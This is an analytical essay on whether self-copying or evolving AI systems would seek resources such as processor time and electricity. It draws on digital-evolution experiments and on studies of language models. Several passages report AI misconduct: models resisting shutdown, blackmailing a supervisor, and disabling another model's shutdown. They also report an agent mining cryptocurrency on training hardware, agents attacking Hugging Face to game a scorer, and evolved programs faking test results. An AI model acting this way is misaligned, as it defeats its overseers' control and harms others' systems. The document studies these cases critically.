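Boudry and his critics agree about the most important danger, which is that natural selection could make AI systems selfish and hard to remove if they reproduced in the wild without human supervision. Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves, but he thinks someone will probably release some eventually, by accident or on purpose. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under central human control.

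They disagree about how near this is. Müller and colleagues point to tests in which language models have copied themselves, sometimes without authorisation, and argue that this ability allows a transition to an ecosystem scenario even though it didn't evolve. They also invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that bans also harm people. He blames excessive caution about nuclear energy for tens of thousands of deaths from fossil-fuel air pollution.

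They also disagree about how bad it would be. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, an AI that copied itself efficiently would eventually divert resources that people need to survive, most obviously energy and computing power. It would not have to be very intelligent, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals with no intelligence at all. Boudry expects something like the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and that people could use domesticated AI to hunt down feral AI.

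As in biology, selection in an ecosystem scenario would favour a bigger energy intake only if it led to more copies. Some programs might spread by breaking into other people's servers, where the owner pays for the electricity but may notice a slow machine or a high bill and delete the program. Suppose a high-power program makes three copies a week and owners delete 60% of them, leaving 1.2. A low-power program makes 1.5 copies a week and loses 10%, leaving 1.35, so it spreads faster. If owners became careless and deleted only 40% of the high-power program's copies, 1.8 would be left and it would come to outnumber the other.

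Programs that rented their own servers would have to earn the rent, so selection would favour those that made money, whether by honest work or by fraud. The rent would cover electricity, so direct competition for power supplies would become likely only once AI systems controlled generators or decided which machines stayed on during a shortage.

### Measuring how close a system is

The difference between breeders and ecosystems is hard to enforce unless regulators can tell when a system is moving from one to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose an "evolvability risk assessment", which would ask whether an AI system and its surroundings contain a working cycle of evolution. They list five properties to check:

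- whether the system can create copies or new instances of itself
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
- whether it can vary, for instance by rewriting or retraining itself
- whether anything selects among the variants, such as benchmarks, sales or success in evading control
- whether it has access to the outside world through browsers, cloud services or robots

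The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' market inherited instructions that varied between agents, and they faced strong selection. The program created new agents automatically. They were harmless because they could only submit answers. An evolving population of agents is therefore not dangerous by itself, and its access to the outside world deserves particular attention.

Rana and Singh would release powerful agents only under fixed conditions, including no acquisition of cloud computing without human approval, no unsupervised deployment of new copies, and shutdown tests that developers specify in advance. The conditions are clear, but none specifies how much variation or selection is acceptable. The ban on unapproved cloud computing matters most for energy, because an agent that could rent servers freely would also get the electricity that powers them.

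They also want developers to record which version descends from which. A company could then count how many copies each version left. If it also metered how much electricity each version used beyond what its tasks required, it could use Price's equation to check whether versions that use extra electricity were becoming more common.

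## What evolving and self-modifying programs have done with limited resources

For decades, researchers have tracked small programs that copy themselves inside a computer and the resources they use, but nobody has yet done the comparable work for commercial AI by counting each version's copies and metering its power. The ecologist Tom Ray developed an early and influential system of such programs, Tierra, in 1990. It recorded each new type's parent and how much processing that type needed to copy itself.

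### Processor time as food

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, treated processor time as energy and memory as space. In his system, Tierra, programs share a block of memory, the "soup", with room for 60,000 instructions, and take turns getting a short slice of processor time. When the soup is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that make errors can be deleted sooner. The system also flips bits at random, so offspring sometimes differ from their parents. Tierra therefore meets Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection without anyone choosing which programs have offspring.

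Ray ran everything on a virtual computer, which exists only as software and has its own machine language. One reason was safety. On a real computer, evolving machine code might turn into viruses that would be hard to eradicate because they kept changing.

He wrote the first program, the ancestor, himself. It has 80 instructions and only copies itself. It finds the markers at its start and end, uses them to calculate its length, reserves that much memory, and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The first copy takes 839 processor steps. After about 400,000 steps, the soup contains roughly 375 programs and the reaper starts running.

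Parasites typically appear within the first few million steps. A single flipped bit can create one. The ancestor's copying routine begins about halfway along the program, and the flip turns the marker there into a copy of the end marker. The program then measures its length as 45 instructions and copies only that part, so its offspring have no copying routine. But Tierra lets programs run each other's code, so a parasite can use the routine of any host close enough in memory. Because it has less to copy, it spreads faster than its host where the rules favour short programs. When hosts become scarce, most parasites can't find a routine to use. The reaper deletes them as their errors build up, and the hosts recover.

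These parasites took information from their hosts but not energy, since they ran the borrowed code on their own processor time. The hosts suffered only from the extra competition. Energy theft began with what Ray called hyper-parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine never returns control. It puts the hyper-parasite's location and length into the parasite's processor, which makes copies of the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites to extinction. Later, programs evolved that could copy themselves only next to similar neighbours. After them came 27-instruction cheats that captured the processor as control passed between those neighbours.

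### Taking more or needing less

Suppose a program gets *s* steps of processor time per turn and needs *k* steps to make a copy. Then

copies per turn = *s*/*k*.

A self-copying program can leave more copies by getting more processor time or by using less of it for each copy. Successful programs in Tierra, a simulation of evolving programs, did both, and the rule for allocating processor time strongly affected which worked better.

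If every program gets equal slices of processor time, a program can gain more only by capturing another program's processor, but any mutation that shortens the copying job reduces the time it needs to copy itself. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray reports that under rules favouring short programs, the programs shrank to a limit of 22, 27 or 30 instructions, depending on the run. The 22-instruction program copies itself in 146 steps, less than a fifth as many as its ancestor needs.

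Ray also switched off mutation and let existing types compete. When he started with programs of 20 lengths, only the eight shortest were left after 30 million steps. In another trial, an 89-instruction program that needed about 40% more steps than normal died out within a million steps against a 79-instruction rival. A longer program, with 93 instructions, lasted about six million steps against the same rival. Needing less processor time was an advantage, as R\* theory predicts when competitors share one scarce resource.

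Ray could also make slices proportional to the memory a program occupied. The table compares the two rules, using 100 steps as an example of an equal slice.

| Program | Steps for first copy | Turns needed with equal slices of 100 steps | Turns needed with one step per instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor, 80 instructions | 839 | 8.4 | 10.5 |
| Shortest, 22 instructions | 146 | 1.5 | 6.6 |

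The short program is nearly six times as fast as the ancestor under the first rule, but only 1.6 times as fast under the second. In long runs with proportional slices, most programs stayed 80 to 89 instructions long for 178 million to 1.44 billion steps, then programs of about 400 to 800 instructions abruptly replaced them. When Ray favoured long programs outright, length usually rose to several hundred instructions, and in one run it passed 23,000. The same ancestor therefore had descendants of 22 instructions or of thousands, depending on how the system divided processor time.

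Proportional slices also left a loophole, because they depended on how much memory a program reserved, not on how much it used. After fifteen billion steps, Ray found a program with 36 instructions that reserved space for 72 and so received twice the processor time. To do this, it had to count down twice for every instruction it copied, so copying took six steps per instruction instead of five. Counting only the copying, a version that reserved just the space it used would need 36 × 5 = 180 steps and get 36 per turn, so it would take five turns. The program Ray found needed 36 × 6 = 216 steps but got 72 per turn, so it could copy itself in three turns, which is why it spread.

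The reaper killed programs based on their age and errors, not their size, so wasting memory left less room for all of them without making this program more likely to die.

This program had a very rigid energy drive. It reserved double the space whether processor time was scarce or plentiful, and it did not measure its supply. No program could increase the total processor time, because the simulator only divided up what was available on Ray's computer.

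### Avida and the experimenter's rewards

Ray suggested inserting useful code into his programs and giving them processor time according to how well that code worked. Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, works in a similar way. As *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains, the experimenter chooses tasks, such as adding two numbers, and any program that performs one gets extra processor time and copies itself faster. *Different evolutionary paths to complexity for small and large populations* (2016), for example, describes experiments that rewarded nine logic functions. The experimenter also sets the size of the bonus.

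Avida keeps the average slice of processor time constant, so a program's bonus for performing a task comes at other programs' expense, according to *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*. Suppose there are 100 programs, the average slice is 100 steps, and performing a task doubles a program's claim on processor time. If only one program performs the task, it gets about 198 steps and each of the others gets about 99.

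| Programs that perform the task | Slice for each of them | Slice for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 steps | 99 steps |
| 50 | 133 steps | 67 steps |
| 99 | 101 steps | 50 steps |
| 100 | 100 steps | – |

The first program with the ability to gain more processor time gets nearly twice the average. Once selection has spread the ability through the whole population, each program is back to 100 steps. The ability persists because a program without it would now be at a serious disadvantage.

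In Avida, the experimenter decides which computations earn a program extra processor time. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which Richard Lenski and his colleagues studied how programs evolve complex abilities. The hardest task was to tell whether two 32-bit numbers were equal. About half the populations evolved this ability, using 17 to 43 instructions. Along the way, some lineages went through mutations that made them worse at reproducing, and in two cases a mutation halved their fitness. If Lenski had stopped rewarding the comparison, the same instructions would have earned no extra time and would only have slowed copying.

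*Evolution of genetic organization in digital organisms* describes Avida as combining a built-in standard of success, self-reproduction, with whatever standard the researcher adds. A program can succeed at reproducing while defeating the purpose of the researcher's standard.

### Passing the test without doing what the experimenter wanted

Ofria once tried to stop the programs in an Avida population from copying themselves any faster. He wanted to study how they coped with harmful mutations without the complication of programs earning extra processor time. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

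Copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise anyway. Ofria discovered that he had been giving the programs the same inputs in every test. They had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they appeared dead in the test even though they copied themselves quickly outside it.

Ofria changed the test inputs to vary as they did in the normal environment. That helped, but programs then evolved to use the random inputs to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

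The tests had missed a way of getting more processor time. Mutants that happened to stop copying on the test inputs survived and passed this behavior to their descendants, without any planning by the programs. Something similar could happen if developers allowed only the AI systems that passed an energy test to have successors.

GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolution, provides cases where an outside score settles everything. The more tests a candidate program passes, the more offspring it is likely to have. Lehman and colleagues describe three ways it went wrong:

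- Researchers asked for a repair to a sorting program and checked whether its output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.
- In other experiments, the score compared a program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and its competitors all received perfect scores.
- Researchers limited how much processor time a candidate could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping did not count as processor use.

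The sleeping programs are the most relevant to the question of energy. Limiting a resource produced programs that used very little of it, but they also did no work. None of the three loopholes gave a program more processor time, because more time would not have given it more offspring.

Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection cannot show how often such failures happen. But they think the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers mean to select and what they actually select. In their account of GenProg, the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs after changing the scores or banning certain actions.

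### Programs that language models rewrite

In Tierra, nearly all changes came from random errors. Newer systems use language models to propose changes that are more likely to be useful. Google's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model modifies some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results.

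*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to speed up a kind of encryption that allows calculations on data while it stays encrypted. A human programmer provides instructions, a first version of the code and the evaluator. AlphaEvolve then generates changes, compiles and scores them, and returns only the best correct programs to its database. It also keeps some variety, for example in program length, so that one type of solution doesn't take over too early.

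AlphaEvolve copies the programs it evolves, which never copy themselves, and whoever runs AlphaEvolve pays for the computing. A variant that used ten times as much processor time would get no more offspring unless it also scored better. If the evaluator measures speed, heavy use of the processor is a disadvantage.

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's uses. Google decides how to use the computing capacity that AlphaEvolve saves in its data centres. The scheduling program gets none of that capacity and does not multiply because of it, whereas a Tierra program that freed up half its processor time could use that time to make more copies of itself.

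*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the rewards that best guided it towards valid solutions. AlphaEvolve has produced many record results in mathematics, but an evaluator that leaves out a constraint could still accept an invalid solution, as GenProg's did when it accepted an empty list.

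The Darwin Gödel Machine applies evolution to agents that write code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely practical, so the newer system tests changes instead. According to *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), the system keeps an archive of agents and repeatedly selects some as parents. Each parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent, which the system either adds to the archive or discards. People chose the tests, and an agent cannot change how the system maintains the archive or selects parents.

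*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole branch of descendants is, so it may keep a mediocre agent with promising offspring. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a software problem. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and have improved their performance in more than one field.

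### Open-ended and scored selection

People owned the computers and paid for the electricity in all of these systems. The systems differed in whether a program could make more copies of itself by getting more processor time.

| System | What varies | What earns copies | Does extra processor time bring more copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Machine instructions | Finishing copies before the reaper comes | Yes, directly |
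| Avida | Machine instructions | Finishing copies, with extra time for chosen tasks | Yes, directly |
| GenProg | Code of a faulty program | Passing tests that people wrote | Only if it raises the score |
| AlphaEvolve | Candidate solutions | A score from the user's evaluator | Only if it raises the score |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Mainly results on tests that people chose | Only if it raises the score |

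In Tierra and Avida, processor time limited copying and programs could affect their own share of it, and they evolved tendencies to gain more. In systems such as GenProg, where an outside score decided which programs survived, evolution found loopholes in the score instead. Nobody designed these systems as a controlled comparison, and they differ in many other ways, so the stronger evidence comes from within Tierra. A program there could gain processor time by reserving more memory than it needed only when Tierra allotted time according to the amount reserved, rather than equally.

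Scored selection can still increase the use of resources by accident. In early experiments, evolving programs grew longer until the search became very slow. Much of the added code did nothing, but Lehman and colleagues explain that it made random changes less likely to hit anything important, so a program's offspring were more likely to work. The score did not penalise length, and the researchers' computer did the copying. In Tierra with equal slices of processor time, the same useless code would have made each program slower to copy.

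As with the arithmetic agents, selecting only for correct answers could favour heavier use of computing. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 test problems with one hour of computing, and a variant solves 62 with ten hours. A developer who counts only solutions will keep the variant, while one who divides solutions by hours will keep the original, which solves 60 an hour against 6.2. But by that second measure, an agent that solved only the ten easiest problems, in one minute, would beat both at 600 an hour. Like GenProg's sleeping programs, it would use little computing mainly because it did little work. A developer would have to require a minimum standard of work as well as penalising heavy use of computing.

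*Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents* leaves for future work the possibility of letting the system change its own archive and selection rules. That change would matter more than allowing agents to edit their own code or tools. If an agent could alter the choice of parents to favour its own descendants, they could multiply without getting better at programming, and running them would take a growing share of the computing.

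## Tests of survival and resource seeking in language models

Programs in Tierra evolved ways of gaining processor time over many generations. A language model might seek a resource without evolving to do so, either by inferring that its task requires one or by imitating the people whose writing it was trained on. Most experiments have tested whether models try to stay in operation, and only a few have given them a resource to gather.

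### Agents that live on energy points

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, ran the most direct test so far. They let language models control agents on a 30-by-30 grid, in the style of Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s. An agent used 2 units of energy to move one square, 1 to stay put and 150 to reproduce. Food on the grid supplied 50 units at a time. An agent could also give energy to a neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy. The program removed any agent that ran out of energy. Masumori and Ikegami explained these rules to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but did not tell them to survive.

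The models gathered food readily. Alone in a world with plenty of food, GPT-4.1 collected nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps, although an agent that moved at every step would have used only 400. Agents could not reproduce in this version, so most of the surplus had no use. In a later version with many agents and a population limit, GPT-4.1-mini stopped exploring once it had enough energy and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o continued.

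To test the effect of scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food. They repeated the test after adding one sentence to tell the model that it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate test, they told an agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. The route was either safe or led through poison that the prompt described as deadly.

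| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed, safe route | Obeyed, poisoned route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
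| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text gives models survival instincts, which can override their instructions, but their table supports a weaker claim. Five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83% of the trials. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so there were probably only six trials of each kind. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials by default and in one of six when an extra sentence described the task as a game. If that sentence made no difference, a gap that wide would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

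The two tests also don't seem to measure the same trait. A dominant drive to survive should have shown up in both, but Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half its trials and walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its energy away and usually refused the poison.

Turning back from the poison may have been sensible anyway. The models that always obeyed got only about half as far north as they did on the safe route, presumably because the poison killed them on the way. If so, agents that turned back gave up no treasure. Killing the other agent also achieved little, since its 20 units would keep the killer alive for at most 20 more steps, and only if it stood still. The agents could not have known, though, that there was no food beyond their view.

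The prompt may explain much of the behaviour. Masumori and Ikegami told the models that they could "die" and could "attack and kill" others, and asked them to describe their "thoughts and feelings". They found similar tendencies when they used milder words for the attack, but the rules still mentioned energy and death. In the scarcity test the models had no task, only a falling energy level and a neighbour with some energy left. Many stories and games begin with this situation, and one agent's announcement, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack", could come from a science-fiction film.

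Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o attacked less when the prompt mentioned a game because it had treated the default version as a real threat. It may instead have played a different character in response to the new prompt. Either way, imitation of human text fits the behaviour best, and they favour that explanation too. Reasoning from a goal fits less well, because nobody had given the agents a goal that energy would serve. Selection can't explain the behaviour, since all the agents in a trial ran the same model with the same rules.

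The energy was only a number in a program, and the models ran on their developers' servers whether that number was 300 or zero.

*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) used a scenario worded more like the question of power supply. Its four agents each had a power level and could draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden power grid. When the battery was small, they emptied it in one round, and by the third turn three of the four were heading for the grid. One of them reasoned that its level of 10 was dangerously low and that it had no other way to survive. In an easier version, an agent with a comfortable level of 29 went for the grid to "secure a power advantage early in the game". That agent was seeking more than it needed to survive, but it described the situation as a game, and the grid was imaginary, like the food in the other simulation.

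### Models that avoided being switched off

Shutdown tests threaten to end the model's run instead of using energy points. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. Thorstad reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

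Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance instead rose from 93% to 97% under stricter wording. Palisade varied both the instruction's wording and its position in the prompt, which may account for the difference.

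Thorstad adds that the shutdown test was one study of one task, in which resisting did no significant harm. He thinks most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind looked for the cause. They rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted the model as complying only if it went straight on to the step that would shut it down, so even pausing to save its answers counted as a failure.

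| What the model knew | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing until the shutdown message appeared | 7% |
| It might get such a message and must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before the maths problems | 100% |
| The same, and it would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No shutdown until the maths was finished | 100% |

The last two rows are the most informative because a model that wanted to stay on for its own sake would have had the most to lose when it faced being wiped and replaced, and would still have had a reason to resist after finishing the maths. Gemini didn't resist in either case. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

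The behaviour therefore fits reasoning from a goal. The model resisted shutdown when it would have ruined an unfinished task, but not once the task was done, as LeCun predicted of the coffee robot. Imitation of fiction fits less well, because fictional machines tend to fight back when they learn they are about to be wiped and replaced. Training may have contributed by rewarding models for finishing tasks. Members of the Palisade team have since agreed that something like a drive to complete the task was largely responsible, and say they never claimed to have found a general wish to survive.

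Gemini also seems to have doubted that the threat was real. In 89% of the cases where it failed to comply despite an advance warning, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda compare its situation to an escape room, where a player who is told that taking the key will end the game might assume that the real puzzle is to take it anyway.

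They do not claim that their wording would work everywhere. Even in this test, 1,000 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. They also say the test was too noisy to rule out a mild preference for staying on.

In the discussion below their post, a critic objected that a model's obedience to clear instructions doesn't show that the instrumental reasoning is absent. The model might well see that staying on helps with most tasks but, for now, care more about doing what it is told. One of the researchers replied that it matters whether a model gets its goal from the prompt or carries one from task to task, because if the goal comes from the prompt, people can put limits there too. The critic thought this made little difference, since a model could conclude anew in every session that it should protect itself.

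They disagree about how far written limits can be relied on, and the same disagreement would arise over electricity. A model that repeatedly concludes it needs more electricity would seek about as much as one that always wants more. But the first would be much easier to manage if a written instruction could reliably stop it.

### Later tests, with and without a goal

In Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed 16 models in a fictional company. In one scenario, emails showed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown, and other models did much the same. Most of them still blackmailed him when they had no assigned goal and the replacement system would have the same aims.

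That last result is hard to explain as reasoning from a task, because the models had no task to protect. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, which fits imitation. Others distrusted the description of their replacement or argued that they were valuable to the company. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including the models' doubts about the set-up. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also criticizes the scenario for leaving harm as the only way for a model to preserve its goals, so models may have treated it as a problem to solve.

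Newer results are mixed. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a team at Google DeepMind found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves when the prompt didn't stress the importance of their goal. The team said businesses rarely use such language in real prompts. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz also left that language out, but still found models protecting other models. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a model it had had positive interactions with.

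A model does not help itself survive by saving another model from shutdown, and no one had emphasized a goal that the other model's shutdown would threaten. The behavior seems more likely to come from imitating human loyalty than from a survival drive or a calculation about the task, although training that rewards cooperation could also produce it.

Training can make a model argue for its own continuation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers deliberately trained toward self-preservation, using sample answers that treat staying in operation as worthwhile. In one sample, the model is asked whether it is alive and says that it isn't in the biological sense, then explains that a shutdown would lose unfinished work and what it has learned about the user. The researchers tested the trained models in 36 new scenarios about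 shutdown, replacement and similar threats. In one conversation that an AI judge scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model argued clearly for its own continuation but neither refused nor deceived anyone.

Language models can express a wish to avoid shutdown without anyone intending it. In 2023, Ethan Perez and colleagues asked models about their preferences and found that those trained more on human feedback expressed a stronger wish to avoid shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which cites that result, warns that choosing to keep running in a test does not show that a model has self-preservation as a goal. The same caution applies to questionnaires, where a model loses nothing by giving either answer.

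### Computing capacity and credentials

A model that takes resources nobody has mentioned is better evidence than one that reacts to a threat in a prompt. Two such cases are well documented, and both were discovered by accident.

*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, describes how the agent diverted some of the graphics chips used for its training to cryptocurrency mining. Alibaba researchers were training ROME to do software tasks. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The company's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the alerts kept returning, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

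The agent mined cryptocurrency without being prompted to, and its tasks did not require it. The researchers call the mining an instrumental side effect of training, which suggests a plan to gain resources, but their account doesn't establish one. It includes no reasoning in which the agent explains what the money would be for, and no count of the episodes. Mining also took computing capacity away from the agent's own training, which would be an odd way to gather resources for its tasks.

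Two other explanations are at least as plausible. The agent could have been imitating its training data, which included about a million code repositories and terminal sessions from developer forums and may well have contained mining software. Training might then have reinforced the behavior by accident, because when an agent starts a mining program and also solves its task, the reward for the solution can strengthen both. It is unclear which of these happened from the available evidence, which comes only from the team that built the agent.

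ROME is still the closest thing to a real case of an agent capturing the resources it runs on. It captured computing capacity that the company had already assigned to the training run, so its mining may not have increased the electricity supply to the servers.

The other case is much larger, and investigators could read the agents' reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking exercises, some of which turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined why.

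The agents were mainly trying to find out how the exercises were scored, so that they could get a passing mark on tasks they couldn't solve. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and for about 60 this was the main motive. Another 30 or so were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR used AI to classify the motives and did not have time to check the results in detail, but it agrees with the AI's reading of the messages.

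The agents also collected things that could be useful for many purposes. Sixty-six of the 100 were interested in shared infrastructure or credentials, and many had no clear idea how the attack would help them but hoped to find something valuable and pass it on. This looks like instrumental convergence in practice, with access to other people's systems as the resource.

The agents treated their own survival quite differently. Some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin or end their own runs, because the results would help the others. One had a very large budget left but believed that the scorer would reject its answer whatever it did. Before agreeing to stop early, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In terms of the battery calculation, *V* had fallen to almost nothing, so staying on was no longer worth much.

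Another agent wrote that its "gut" told it not to throw away its remaining budget, then decided that fairness required it to keep its promise. That sounds like imitation of a person in a dilemma, but the agent still apparently put fairness ahead of survival.

Reasoning from a goal fits the main motive best. Reward in training may have produced that motive, since agents trained to get good scores might learn to care about the scorer, but METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose. Selection played no evident part, because OpenAI started all the agents itself and success did not cause them to multiply. Since December 2024, researchers have reported that some models can copy themselves in tests, though that alone would not amount to selection.

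### Whether any model sought electricity

None of these studies found a language model seeking electricity. The agents in the simulations sought numbers labelled as energy or power. ROME diverted chips, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face sought information and access. In the shutdown tests, the models tried to keep running, but nothing suggests that they tried to secure their machines' power supply.

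The evidence that language models lack a drive to secure their own power supply is weak, because hardly anyone has tested for one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviews two self-preservation studies, one of them by Anthropic, and finds that neither tested whether models acquire resources or take precautions well in advance. A maths problem gives a model no reason to consider electricity, and a model in a chat usually has no data on how much it is using.

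In a better test, researchers would give an agent a long job in a data centre, show it how much power it draws and let it request more. To see which explanation best fits the requests, they could vary whether extra power speeds up the work, whether the prompt refers to survival or to saving energy, and whether the job is already finished.

Another useful test would ask the agent to divide a limited supply of electricity between itself and another model. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a similar test for replacement, in which a model decides whether a new system should replace an old one, first in the role of the old system and then in the role of the new one. If it objects to the cost of switching only when it would be the one replaced, it is favouring itself. An agent that always gave the larger share of electricity to whichever system it was playing would show the same bias.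 For the drive to count as dominant, the agent would have to keep taking the larger share even when that made its own work worse.
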